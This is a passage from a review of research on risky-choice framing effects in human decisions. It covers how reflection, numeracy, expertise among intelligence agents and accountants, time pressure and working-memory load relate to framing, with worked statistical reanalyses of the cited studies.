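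In two experiments published in 2018 in *Frontiers in Psychology*, Mandel and Kapler found no evidence that more reflective people were less susceptible to framing. They tested 190 Canadian undergraduates and 316 workers from an online labour market. Participants imagined that a $600 investment had gone bad, and chose between a sure option and a gamble. The sure option was described as either keeping exactly one third of the money or losing exactly two thirds. The researchers varied which option came first, because people tend to favour the first one listed. Need for cognition, the cognitive reflection test, self-rated numeracy and a measure of open-minded thinking each failed to predict who chose in line with the frame. This was also true when the analysis took account of how strongly people preferred their chosen option.

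These two experiments can rule out only large effects. Suppose the less reflective half of a sample has a framing gap of 22 points and the more reflective half has a gap of 11. The shares choosing in line with the frame would be 61% and 55.5%, a difference of 5.5 points. The standard error of that difference is also about 5.5 points with 316 people, and about 7 with 190. Researchers would usually miss an effect of that size. Using the whole range of trait scores, as Mandel and Kapler recommend, helps somewhat, but not enough to make up for the small samples.

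Kühberger reviewed this research in 2023 and found no consistent relationship between thinking style and risky-choice framing. Holmes and colleagues' study of sentences comparing girls with boys supports the same conclusion. The best evidence therefore suggests that, when people see only one description, enjoying thinking makes little difference to framing effects on average. Evidence is more limited for cognitive reflection, which LeBoeuf and Shafir did not measure.

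### When more able people show larger effects

In some studies, the people best equipped to analyse a problem were the most affected by its wording. Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010), in *Memory reflected in our decisions*, tested the working memory of 85 students by having them check sums while remembering letters. The students then answered the disease problem in one wording, on a scale from 1 (definitely the sure programme) to 7 (definitely the gamble). Their statistical model predicted these ratings for students one standard deviation above and below the average:

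| Working memory | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3.06 | 4.80 |
| Low | 4.81 | 3.67 |

The students with better memories showed the usual framing effect, and those with worse memories showed the reverse. The difference was statistically significant, but the reversal is a reason to doubt it. People who struggle to hold the problem in mind might ignore its wording, but it is hard to see why they would gamble more when they read about lives saved. With 85 students in the whole experiment, a significant result is likely to overstate the true difference, perhaps by a lot.

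*Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk* (Fitz, Stecuła and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern for numeracy in a much larger sample of 2,813 American adults, surveyed in May 2023. The White House and congressional Republicans had just agreed to raise the federal borrowing limit, but Congress had not yet voted. Participants imagined that raising the limit would affect 6 million jobs, and chose between two deals. Under the gain wording, one deal would preserve 2 million jobs for certain and the other had a one-third chance of preserving all 6 million. Under the loss wording, the first deal would lose 4 million jobs for certain and the second had a two-thirds chance of losing all 6 million.

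In the whole sample, 67% chose the sure deal under the gain wording and 41% under the loss wording, a gap of 26 points, which is typical of such problems. The researchers then divided people by their scores on an 11-question numeracy test. After adjusting for education, income, political knowledge, personality and other differences, they estimated that the highly numerate chose the sure deal 72% of the time under the gain wording and gambled 63% of the time under the loss wording. For the less numerate, the figures were 63% and 56%. The framing gaps are therefore

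highly numerate: 0.72 − (1 − 0.63) = 0.35

less numerate: 0.63 − (1 − 0.56) = 0.19

The 16-point difference is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Without the adjustments, the gaps are about 39 and 16 points, and the difference between them rises to about 23 points.

Fitz and colleagues suggest two reasons but could not determine which was right. Numerate people may react more strongly to the difference between an impossible outcome and a possible one, or they may concentrate on calculations and neglect the gist.

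Other evidence on numeracy is mixed. Kakinohana and Pilati also found that people with higher scores on a short numeracy test were more affected by the format of the fuel figures, with a correlation of 0.19. This may be because they more often answered correctly in the clearer format, fuel per 100 kilometres. Someone who answers correctly only in that format shows a large effect, while someone who answers incorrectly in both formats shows none.

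In *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, Peters and Levin (2008) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict that of Fitz and colleagues. They asked people to rate how attractive each option was and to choose between them. The ratings almost fully accounted for the choices of highly numerate people, but the frame had a large additional effect on the choices of less numerate people. This suggests that highly numerate people combined the numbers into an overall judgement, while less numerate people responded more to the words. But the frame could also have affected the ratings. If "200 saved" makes the sure programme look more attractive, a numerate person who chooses the more attractive option is still following the frame, but that influence appears in the analysis as an effect of the rating.

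### Could random answers explain the result?

Careless or confused answers could also explain the finding on numeracy. Some people in online surveys click through without reading, and others give up on a question that confuses them. They choose the sure option about half the time whatever the wording, so they show no framing gap. They are also likely to do badly on a numeracy test and end up in the less numerate group. That group would then show a smaller gap even if the wording had the same effect on everyone who considered the question properly.

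Let *r* be the share of less numerate people who answer at random, and suppose that the rest have the same gap as the highly numerate. Then

0.19 = (1 − *r*) × 0.35

*r* = 1 − 0.19/0.35 ≈ 0.46

So the whole difference would disappear if about 46% of the less numerate, and none of the highly numerate, answered at random. Random answers on that scale would produce these choices:

| Share choosing the sure deal | Highly numerate | Less numerate, if 46% answered at random | Less numerate, actual estimate |
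|---|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | 72% | 62% | 63% |
| Loss wording | 37% | 43% | 44% |
| Framing gap | 35 points | 19 points | 19 points |

The close fit is not strong evidence for random answering, because *r* was chosen to make the gaps match and the two groups liked the sure deal about equally overall. Almost anything that weakened the framing effect among the less numerate would fit the figures about as well.

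It is harder to believe that 46% of the less numerate participants answered at random. Fitz and colleagues had already excluded 650 of their original 3,463 participants for failing an attention check. Some inattentive people will have passed it by luck. If they were guessing among five answers, for example, 650 failures would imply about 160 lucky passes. Even if all 160 were in the less numerate group, they would make up only about a tenth of it. If 10% of the highly numerate also answered at random, the share required among the less numerate would rise to 51%. The unadjusted gaps would require 59%.

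The attention check could have missed some people, though, because it came before the framing question in a long survey and their attention may have lapsed later. It also can't detect people who read the question carefully but don't understand a one-third probability. Fewer than half of the sample correctly answered a test question that involved assessing a probability. If some of these people chose arbitrarily, the finding would still be about numeracy, but it would mean that people need to understand the options before the wording can sway them, not that skill with numbers makes people more suggestible.

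Another result is hard to explain by random answers alone. Under the loss wording, the estimated share of less numerate people who gambled fell from 76% at the lowest level of need for cognition to 37% at the highest. Random answering moves a share towards 50%, so it could not have raised the figure to 76%, well above the 63% for highly numerate people, or lowered it to 37%. Among the highly numerate, the share who gambled rose with need for cognition, from 51% to 74%. So enjoying thinking seemed to weaken the effect of the loss wording on less numerate people and strengthen it on highly numerate people. This is almost the reverse of what Simon, Fagley and Halleran reported, though they relied on people's own ratings of their maths ability.

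This pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much. The percentages are a model's predictions for the ends of the scale, where few people usually score. Fitz and colleagues also expected the pattern under the gain wording but did not find it. Random or confused answers probably account for part of the difference between the numeracy groups. They would account for all of it only if they were much more common than the attention check suggests. A simple test would be to follow the framing question with a choice in which one deal is plainly better. People who picked the worse deal about half the time would be answering at random.

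Random answers can also hide a benefit of reflection. Suppose that 30% of less reflective people answer at random and the wording produces a 30-point gap among the rest. The gap for the whole group is 0.70 × 30 = 21 points. If only 5% of more reflective people answer at random and the gap among the rest is 22 points, the gap for that group is 0.95 × 22, also about 21 points. A single-frame study would show no difference between the groups, although reflection had reduced the effect of the wording by about a quarter among people who did not answer at random.

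Some evidence suggests that carelessness was not the main reason for LeBoeuf and Shafir's null result. People who answer at random switch against the frame as often as with it. If carelessness had made the less reflective students inconsistent, a larger share of their switches should have gone against the frame. The researchers found no significant difference in this share, but only about 80 students switched on the disease problem, too few for a precise comparison.

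## Experts, accountants and fuzzy-trace theory

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that people who handle numbers or risks for a living won't show smaller framing effects than other people. They would if the effects came from weak arithmetic or inexperience. According to the theory, people store both the exact details of a problem and a simple gist of it, and experienced adults rely mainly on the gist. Framing effects then come from grasping what a problem means, so skill with numbers offers little protection. This might help explain why Fitz and colleagues found a larger gap among highly numerate people.

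### How gist produces a framing effect

Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, describe three representations that a reader of the disease problem forms at the same time:

| Representation | Gain wording | Loss wording | Option it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers | 200 saved, or a 1/3 chance of 600 saved | 400 die, or a 2/3 chance that 600 die | Neither, because the averages are equal |
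| Ordinal gist (more or less) | Fewer saved but more surely, or more saved but less surely | Fewer deaths but more surely, or more deaths but less surely | Neither, because each option is better in one respect |
| Categorical gist (some or none) | Save some, or save some or none | Some die, or some or none die | The sure programme for gains, the gamble for losses |

People rely on the simplest representation that lets them tell the options apart, which here is the categorical gist. Under the gain wording, both programmes may save some people, but only the gamble may save nobody. Saving some people is better than saving none, so this favours the sure programme. Under the loss wording, both programmes may let some people die, but only the gamble may let nobody die, which favours the gamble.

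The exact numbers still have some influence. *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* (Reyna, 2018) gives the example of a gamble with a one-third chance of saving 630 people instead of 600. The higher number makes the gamble better on average, which weakens the preference for the sure programme by an amount that depends partly on a person's numeracy. But framing effects can occur without the numbers. *A new intuitionism* (Reyna, 2012) reviews experiments in which the effect grew when researchers deleted the numbers. Prospect theory has trouble explaining this result because it attributes the effect to how people value the numbers.

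Fuzzy-trace theory also differs from dual-process theory in treating reflection as a separate process that checks for mistakes and inconsistencies. This process can lead people to change an answer that conflicts with an earlier one, but someone who has seen only one wording has no such conflict to notice. The theory therefore fits LeBoeuf and Shafir's finding that reflective students did better only when they saw both wordings.

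### Removing part of the gamble

The two theories disagree about the words "2/3 chance that nobody is saved". In prospect theory, an outcome of zero has a value of zero. With the square root as a stand-in for diminishing value, the gamble under the gain wording is worth

1/3 × √600 + 2/3 × √0 ≈ 8.2 + 0

so removing the zero part should leave the framing gap as it was. In fuzzy-trace theory, the zero part causes the effect. Without it, both programmes come down to saving some people under the gain wording and letting some people die under the loss wording, and the gap should disappear.

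Removing the nonzero part leaves a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts a larger gap here because the contrast between some and none stands alone. In *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) note that prospect theory also predicts a larger gap if people value only the outcomes they read about. If people fill in the missing outcome, prospect theory predicts no change. The version without the zero part is therefore a better test of the two theories.

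Kühberger and Tanner ran this test in 2010 with 558 people from the United States and Europe. Each person answered four problems about environmental risks. All four had the same wording and the same part of the gamble removed or left in.

| Gamble | Prospect theory predicts | Fuzzy-trace theory predicts | Chose the sure option (gain, loss) | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | A gap | A gap | 70%, 39% | 31 points |
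| Zero part removed | The same gap | No gap | 48%, 52% | −4 points |
| Other part removed | A larger gap | A larger gap | 77%, 22% | 55 points |

Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,119 Chinese participants and found the same pattern. In two further studies of about 900 people each, the pattern held when they changed the probabilities and when they made one option better on average. This is strong evidence that prospect theory doesn't fully explain the framing effect.

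### Objections to the gist explanation

Removing part of a gamble's description also changes how good or bad the gamble sounds. Tombu and Mandel (2015) proposed that people simply prefer the option with the more positive description. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, turned this idea into a score. A description gets +1 if it mentions only the good outcome, −1 if it mentions only the bad one, and 0 if it mentions both.

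Under the gain wording, "200 people will be saved" scores +1 and the complete gamble scores 0, so the sure programme is ahead by 1. Without the zero part, the gamble mentions only people saved and also scores +1, so the options tie. With only the zero part, the gamble scores −1, and the sure programme is ahead by 2. The loss wording reverses these differences. The score therefore gives the same three predictions as fuzzy-trace theory, without assuming that people reduce numbers to "some" and "none".

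DeKay and Dou tried to separate the two explanations by describing each programme in three ways, with the good outcome, the bad outcome or both. That gave nine pairs of descriptions for gains and nine for losses. They tested samples of 906 and 521 people, and a later replication included 1,697. In the replication, their model scored 7,556 on a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, and two versions of fuzzy-trace theory scored 7,580 and 7,691. The models ranked in the same order in all three samples. The comparison doesn't entirely favour the positive-description account, because the better version of fuzzy-trace theory left an unexplained framing effect about a third smaller than their model did.

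Neither account predicts a framing effect when the sure programme is described as saving 200 people and not saving 400, and the gamble is also described completely. But DeKay and Dou found an effect about half the usual size, measured in log-odds. It was statistically significant in the two larger samples but not among the 521 students. DeKay's 2026 replication, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, is the more convincing test because 477 people chose between complete descriptions. It also casts doubt on Kühberger's 1995 finding that fully describing the sure option eliminates the effect.

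An earlier analysis by Dou (2019) had a similar result. Once the analysis accounted for gist, the wording had little effect in a set of studies compiled by supporters of fuzzy-trace theory, but it still had a large effect in a new preregistered study. People may still see saved lives as gains and deaths as losses when they read about both outcomes, in which case prospect theory could explain part of the effect.

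The word "some" also causes a difficulty. The theory treats saving all 600 people as a case of saving some, so "some" has to mean "some and possibly all". The gist of the sure programme is then that some and possibly all will be saved under one wording, and that some and possibly all will die under the other. Those are different prospects, so a person who relies on these gists is responding to a difference much like the one in the "at least" reading, rather than treating equivalent options differently, as the theory's supporters usually claim.

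### Intelligence agents

Reyna (2018) argues that people rely more on gist as they grow up and, in adulthood, as they gain experience in a field. In spinner games for toy prizes, young children's choices roughly follow the average outcomes, and framing effects appear at older ages. If this trend continues into working life, experienced professionals should show larger framing effects than students.

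Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, tested this with 30 risky-choice problems in gain and loss frames. According to the magazine The Psychologist, the participants were 63 students, 54 college-educated adults and 36 staff of a federal agency, of whom 77% were special agents and 16% were administrators. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their choices. The college-educated adults were less biased than the agents but about as biased as the students, and sometimes more so. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making* reports that the agents were also more willing than the students to gamble with lives when the options were worded as losses.

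These results are good evidence that a career spent judging risks doesn't make people immune to wording, but much weaker evidence that experience increases framing effects. Agents differ from students in age, training and the kind of person who applies for the job and gets it. These agents had also volunteered for the study, and all came from one agency, where they had worked for an average of seven years. Comparing them with the other adults doesn't show whether experience is the cause, because the researchers chose those adults to resemble the students, and they had not been through the agency's selection. If selection explains the difference, new recruits should show framing effects as large as those of veterans, whereas the effects should grow with years of service if experience explains it.

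The agents may be confident because a clear gist makes a choice feel obvious, but their agency may also hire and promote people who sound sure of themselves.

Thirty problems give a fairly reliable score for each person, but the comparison includes only 36 agents and 63 students. With groups of that size, a difference between the averages must be at least about 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so a significant result may overstate the true difference.

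The researchers also used a manipulation derived from fuzzy-trace theory to make the students show as much bias as the agents. Reyna, Roue and colleagues list this study among those in which removing parts of the gamble made framing effects appear and disappear. Changing the problem can therefore produce an effect as large as the agents', but the agents' own effect may have had a different cause.

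### Certified public accountants

The 2025 study by Reyna, Roue and colleagues is a stronger test, because it was larger and its experts were good with numbers. It compared 648 students with 259 certified public accountants recruited at continuing-education sessions, who had an average of 11 years' experience. Accountants must pass exams in calculation, and their training includes the theory of rational choice.

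Each participant answered the disease problem and a problem about a company facing a $300,000 fine for pollution, with one worded as a gain and the other as a loss. In the pollution problem, the sure option saved the company $100,000 under the gain wording and cost it $200,000 under the loss wording. The instructions stressed that all the numbers were exact, so the "at least" reading can't easily explain the results.

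| | Students | Accountants |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option, gain wording | 70% | 58% |
| Sure option, loss wording | 36% | 22% |
| Framing gap | 35 points | 36 points |

The accountants gambled more than the students overall, but the wording affected them about as much. The gap in gambling between the two wordings differed by about 1 point between the groups, with a standard error of about 5. The accountants' true gap could easily be 10 points smaller or larger than the students', but it is very unlikely to be half the size.

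The same pattern appears in individual answers. Among the accountants, 49% chose the sure option both times or the gamble both times, as did 42% of the students. Of those who switched, 113 accountants and 301 students did so in the direction the framing effect predicts, while 20 accountants and 75 students switched in the opposite direction. Everyone saw both a gain and a loss, but the change of topic probably hid the connection between the two problems. The framing effect was no smaller on the second problem than on the first, which fits the view that people become consistent by recognising a problem they have already answered.

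#### Business problems

The framing effect was smaller on the business problem than on the disease problem for both accountants and students, so accounting expertise may not explain the difference. The published statistics imply gaps of roughly 45 points on the disease problem and 26 on the business problem, averaged over the two groups.

If accountants' training protected them, the gap should have fallen more for them than for the students. Reyna, Roue and colleagues found no sign of this. But the difference between the two reductions has a standard error of nearly 10 points, so the study would probably not have detected an extra reduction of 15 points among accountants. It therefore rules out only a large benefit of working in a familiar field.

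The business problem was also an imperfect test. About four fifths of the accountants worked mainly in audit or tax, and deciding whether to gamble on a pollution fine is not obviously part of either job. The gain version of the gamble was also awkwardly worded, with a two-thirds chance that "a $0 punitive fine will be saved". A hurried reader could think this meant the company would pay nothing. That mistake would make the gamble more attractive under the gain wording and shrink the gap between the gain and loss versions for everyone.

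The result also fits poorly with fuzzy-trace theory. If experience in a field makes people rely more on gist, accountants should have shown a larger gap than students on the business problem. The study found no such difference, and the two groups' overall gaps were almost identical, unlike those of agents and students. Together, the two studies give stronger support to the claim that expertise doesn't protect people from framing than to the claim that it makes them more susceptible.

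#### Reflection scores

Participants also took a three-question cognitive reflection test. A third of each group answered all three questions correctly, compared with 17% across 35 earlier studies. The framing gaps at each score were:

| Correct answers | Students | Accountants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 points | 33 points |
| 1 | 38 points | 30 points |
| 2 | 36 points | 56 points |
| 3 | 44 points | 25 points |

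Among students with no correct answers, 34% gambled under the gain wording and 52% under the loss wording. Among those with three, the figures were 25% and 68%. The wording thus had a larger effect on more reflective students, the opposite of what dual-process theory would suggest.

Most of the increase in the gap came between zero correct answers and one. From one to three, the gap rose by only about 5 points, less than the standard error of that rise. As with numeracy, careless answers may partly explain why the gap was small among the lowest scorers.

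Among accountants, the framing gap did not rise or fall steadily with score. Only about 50 to 80 accountants had each score, so the jump to 56 points and the drop to 25 may be largely due to chance. The gap was smallest among the accountants with the highest scores, so reflection might help experts more than it helps students, but 25 points is still about the size of an ordinary framing effect.

#### When one option is better on average

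The disease and business problems gave accountants little use for their arithmetic, because the two options had equal averages. Reyna, Roue and colleagues therefore added the Allais paradox, a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais in 1953:

| | Safer option | Riskier option | Chose the riskier option |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing | 54% of students, 55% of accountants |
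| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing | 90% of students, 85% of accountants |

The riskier option is worth $390,000 more on average in both cases. Under the standard theory of rational choice, a person may prefer the safer or the riskier option but should have the same preference both times, because the only change in the second choice is that an 89% chance of $1 million in each option becomes an 89% chance of nothing. Fuzzy-trace theory attributes the shift to the categorical gist of the choices. Only the riskier option can leave a person with nothing in the first choice, but both options can in the second, so people compare the sizes of the prizes instead.

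Participants with the highest reflection scores took the riskier option more often in both choices, which suggests that they paid more attention to the averages. But the difference between the two choices did not shrink significantly. People can calculate well and still give special weight to the possibility of getting nothing.

Reyna, Roue and colleagues also point out that people gambled more in the first Allais choice than in the gain versions of the framing problems, and attribute this to the gamble's higher average payoff. But the chance of getting nothing was 1% in the Allais gamble and 67% in the others. Almost any theory would predict more gambling at 1%, so this comparison is weak evidence about the role of gist.

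### Problems from people's own work

Experts may resist framing effects because they know from experience that two descriptions mean the same thing, and because the choice of words tells them little if they already know the background facts. This knowledge should help most when the descriptions are of a single familiar fact, such as a treatment's survival rate. It helps less in choosing between a sure option and a gamble with the same average, where the decision depends on attitude to risk, so the case for expert resistance doesn't depend on accountants being good at hypothetical gambles. Reyna, Roue and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 1992 paper by the psychologist James Shanteau, for the argument that experts are less prone to biases, especially in their own field.

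In *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, Mayiwar (2025) tested Norwegian professionals on choices adapted to their work. The main aim was to compare decisions made for oneself with those made for others, but every participant answered both a gain and a loss version, in random order. They rated their preference from 1 (strongly for the safe option) to 9 (strongly for the risky one).

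| Participants | Problem | Average, gain wording | Average, loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 financial advisers | Pension investment | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 237 local government staff, mostly leaders | Layoffs | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| 239 hospital staff, mostly leaders | Layoffs | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 590 employees and leaders from various organisations | Salary negotiation | 3.3 | 3.6 |

The wording had a statistically significant effect in all four samples. The shifts were small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and the average stayed on the safe side of the scale in every sample. The general sample, whose problem was not specific to their jobs, shifted about as much as the professionals, so the small shifts are little evidence that experts partly resist framing.

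A likelier reason for the small shifts is that everyone answered two versions of the same problem in one sitting, and many may have kept their second rating close to their first. Researchers could test whether familiarity with the work makes a difference by giving each professional only one wording and giving the same problems to people outside the profession.

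## Experiments on time pressure, mental load and decision speed

Researchers can't randomly assign people an occupation or a taste for effortful thinking, but they can control how long people have to decide. If haste causes framing effects, a tight deadline should enlarge them and extra time should shrink them. Deadlines of about one second tend to enlarge them in choices between simple gambles. But people without a deadline in those experiments took only about two seconds to choose, so the results don't show that slowing down helps.

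### One-second deadlines

Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016), in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*, gave 195 California students a series of hypothetical money choices. On each trial, the student received a sum such as $78 and chose between a sure option and a gamble. The gamble offered a 26% chance of keeping the $78 and a 74% chance of losing it. The sure option read "Keep $20" on some trials and "Lose $58" on others, both of which left the student with $20. Each student made 144 of these choices with no time limit and 144 with a one-second limit.

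Without the time limit, students gambled 40% of the time under the gain wording and 59% under the loss wording, a framing gap of 19 points. With the limit, they gambled 31% and 65% of the time, a gap of 34 points.

The deadline was not the only difference between the two conditions. The researchers told students to respond quickly in one and, in most versions, to maximise their money in the other, and students saw their winnings after each choice only when they had no deadline. Two further experiments paid participants for their points and gave the same feedback in both conditions. The gap still grew:

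| Experiment | People analysed | Slower condition (average time) | Gap | Faster condition (average time) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | No limit (2.1 s) | 19 points | 1 s limit (0.56 s) | 34 points |
| 2 | 13 | No limit (1.6 s) | 13 points | 1.25 s limit (0.67 s) | 18 points |
| 3 | 52 | 3 s limit (1.4 s) | 4 points | 1 s limit (0.67 s) | 14 points |

Careless answers can't explain this, because they would have moved both percentages towards 50%. In the first experiment, both moved away from it.

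The average times in the table matter more for the question of reflection. Two seconds is a short time to think, so these experiments compare very fast choices with fast ones. In the third experiment, the gap fell from 14 points to 4 when people took about three quarters of a second longer. That is enough time to look at the second option, or to work out that losing $58 of $78 leaves $20, but not to list reasons or weigh up one's attitude to risk.

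### Longer deadlines

Experiments with longer deadlines have found the opposite. In 1993 Svenson and Benson gave people 40 seconds to answer the disease problem and some choices between lotteries. Guo and colleagues note that this limit reduced framing effects, which suggests that the effects build up as people think. Igou and Bless (2004), in *More thought*, also found the largest framing effects among people who spent more time on the decision, whether they had a longer limit or more motivation to think. In one comparison, they set limits of 35 and 95 seconds.

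Igou and Bless's *On undesirable consequences of thinking* (2007) reports that effortful thinking strengthened framing effects when people had to add information of their own to make sense of the scenario, but not when the context made this less necessary. This makes sense if the wording influences what people add. Someone who reads about 200 people being saved may use the extra time to imagine the survivors, much as query theory would predict.

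The experiments with short deadlines used pie charts and repeated gambles, while those with long deadlines used written scenarios, so their results can't simply be combined into a single curve in which framing effects shrink over the first two seconds and grow over the next minute. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, suggest that this difference in format may explain the conflict, since time pressure has increased framing effects in studies that used pictures and reduced them in studies with more text. A hurried reader may not take in enough of a paragraph for its wording to have much effect, whereas people take in a coloured circle at once. Researchers would need to test short and long deadlines on both formats to separate the effect of format from that of time.

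Wider research on risk taking suggests that time pressure does not always push people toward the choice the frame favours. Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, analysed 213 effects from 83 papers and found that time pressure increased risk taking in some cases and decreased it in others. A decrease was more likely when outcomes were described as losses. If this held for two descriptions of the same problem, time pressure would shrink the framing gap, because the gap depends on people gambling more under the loss wording. *Tempus Fugit* reports a similar pattern in two experiments, where time pressure did not change attitudes to risky gains but made people more cautious about risky losses.

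Those two experiments used separate gambles over gains and over losses, so they didn't measure framing itself. They still pose a problem for one explanation of Guo and colleagues' result, which is that the loss wording makes people treat the sure option as a loss, and time pressure strengthens the urge to gamble to avoid losses. If so, time pressure should also make people gamble more when they face actual losses.

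### Where hurried people look

Roberts and colleagues repeated Guo and colleagues' first experiment while tracking participants' eyes. They analysed the choices of 45 students and the eye movements of 40 of them.

| | No limit | One-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gambled, gain wording | 52% | 34% |
| Gambled, loss wording | 64% | 64% |
| Looked at the gamble first, gain wording | 42% | 32% |
| Looked at the gamble first, loss wording | 58% | 60% |
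| Chose after a single look | 12% | 54% |

Under a deadline, the framing gap grew from 12 points to 30, but only because people gambled less under the gain wording. The deadline also made people more likely to look at the sure option first, again only under the gain wording.

People could choose where to look before reading anything because the display always used one shade of grey for money kept and another for money lost. A sure gain was a solid circle in the "keep" shade, which people could notice from the corner of the eye. A sure loss was a solid circle in the "lose" shade, and the gamble beside it had at least a slice in the "keep" shade. Consistent with this explanation, hurried people were more likely to look first at gambles with a high chance of winning, which had a larger "keep" slice.

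Hurried people also stopped looking sooner. More than half of their choices followed a single look, and people who had looked at only one option nearly always chose it. These two changes can enlarge the framing gap together even if people evaluate what they see in the same way as before. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much. If people always choose the only option they look at, the part of the gap that comes from single-look choices is the share of such choices multiplied by the difference in first looks between the wordings:

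no limit: 0.117 × (0.58 − 0.42) ≈ 0.02

one-second limit: 0.544 × (0.68 − 0.40) ≈ 0.15

The figures in brackets are the shares who looked at the sure option first under the gain and loss wordings. Without a limit, the other 88% of choices must have had a gap of about 11 points to produce the overall gap of 12. If the remaining choices had the same gap under the deadline, the total would be

0.15 + 0.456 × 0.11 ≈ 0.20

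So changes in looking would raise the gap from 12 points to about 20, nearly half of the actual increase. The rest may come from how people decided whether to keep looking. Hurried people who looked at both options tended to choose the second, as if they had moved on because the first was not good enough. A person who saw a sure loss, then looked at the gamble and chose it, would add to the framing effect.

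Under the deadline, many people looked at only one of the two options, and even a perfectly logical person would have trouble choosing consistently without seeing both. The framing effect among hurried people may therefore be weak evidence of what their intuition would favour if they had seen everything. This weakens the usual dual-process interpretation, in which a deadline interrupts deliberation and reveals the intuitive answer.

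The attention account also has weaknesses. Roberts and colleagues did not control where people looked, so some people may have looked first at an option because they already favoured it. They had preregistered a prediction that looking at the sure option first would strengthen the framing effect under both wordings, but it failed. Hurried people instead tended to choose whatever they looked at first under either wording, and the researchers developed that part of their explanation after seeing the results.

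A supporter of dual-process theory could also reply that an eye movement towards the "keep" colour is itself a fast, intuitive response to the frame. That may be right, but if hurried people go wrong because they look at only one option, the practical advice is to look at the other one too, which takes about a second and very little reflection.

The sample was also unusually careful. Of the 61 people who completed the experiment, the researchers excluded 14 for often choosing a clearly worse option even with unlimited time. Guo and colleagues excluded 22 of 74 people from their third experiment for similar mistakes. According to *Risk time pressure and selection effects*, dropping people who miss a deadline can leave a sample that doesn't represent the population. These exclusions should not bias the comparison between conditions much, since the same people made choices with and without the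 short limit. But less careful people might respond differently to a deadline.

#### A replication from 2026

In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used almost the same task with 26 Chinese students and reported a far larger effect. Without a time limit, students gambled 36% of the time under the gain wording and 49% under the loss wording. With a one-second limit, they gambled 11% and 85% of the time, so the gap rose from 13 percentage points to 74.

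The eye movements explain only part of this. As in the earlier study, the deadline made people more likely to look at the sure option first under the gain wording but did not affect first looks under the loss wording. Gambling under the loss wording still rose by 36 points, so something other than the first look must have caused that increase.

Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. Under the deadline, the average looking times for the two options add up to about 1.1 seconds, but students took about 0.67 seconds to answer. In untimed trials with loss wording, students gambled 69% of the time when the sure option was on the left and 57% when it was on the right. Each position came up equally often, so the overall figure should be about 63%, not the published 49%. The direction of the result agrees with the earlier experiments, but its size is not reliable.

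In a second experiment with 24 students, one option appeared half a second before the other. The framing gap did not grow significantly under the deadline. But under the loss wording, hurried students gambled 71% of the time when the gamble appeared first and 53% when the sure loss did. This is better evidence for the role of attention than eye tracking alone, because the experimenters controlled which option students saw first.

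### Mental load

Researchers can also make deliberation harder without a deadline, by having people hold something else in mind while they decide. On the dual-process account, this should enlarge framing effects because deliberation, unlike the intuitive response, depends on working memory.

In 2008 Whitney, Rinehart and Hinson asked people to choose between a sure option, worded as keeping or losing part of a sum, and a gamble for all of it. On half the trials, people had to remember a string of random letters while choosing. *Working memory loads differentially influence frame-induced bias and normative choice*, by Hinson, Whitney and colleagues, reports that the usual framing effect appeared in that study with and without the letters. People remembering letters gambled less overall and chose faster. If the load had released an intuitive response to the frame, it should have reduced gambling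 under the gain wording and increased it under the loss wording. The general drop suggests that people took the sure option to save effort.

In a 2019 experiment, Hinson and colleagues found a larger framing effect under mental load. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, which had to remember five letters, one pleasant word, one unpleasant word or nothing while making 80 choices. In most choices, one option was better on average, so the researchers could also count mistakes. After each choice, they asked a true-or-false question about the options.

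The group remembering letters showed the largest framing effect, made more mistakes and knew less about the options it had just seen. The emotional words had no reliable effect on mistakes or knowledge. Hinson and colleagues conclude that framing effects may arise because people don't engage with the task, rather than because they react emotionally. This resembles the attention account, because a person who has taken in only part of the problem has less information to counter the frame's influence.

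However, the experiment is weaker evidence about wording, because the "gain" and "loss" choices were different problems rather than the same problem in different words. The "gain" choices offered a sure $5 and mostly favourable gambles, while the "loss" choices offered a sure loss of $5 and mostly unfavourable gambles. Each group also had only about 20 people, which is a small number for comparing effect sizes between groups.

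In a small study, Corbin and colleagues found larger framing effects in people with better working memory. If a shortage of working memory caused framing effects, these people should have shown smaller ones. The evidence on mental load is therefore mixed, and the clearest effect of load is that people take in less information.

### Why fast answers aren't always intuitive

Some researchers set no deadline and compare people who answer quickly with people who answer slowly. The economist Ariel Rubinstein did this in 2013 for a range of problems. Fast responders did worse on several problems with a clear right answer, but they answered risky-choice framing problems much like slow responders did.

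A difference in decision speed would have been hard to interpret anyway, because people also choose quickly when the choice is easy. Someone who strongly prefers certainty can choose the sure programme at once without relying on a hasty intuition, while someone with no clear preference may take a long time and then choose almost at random.

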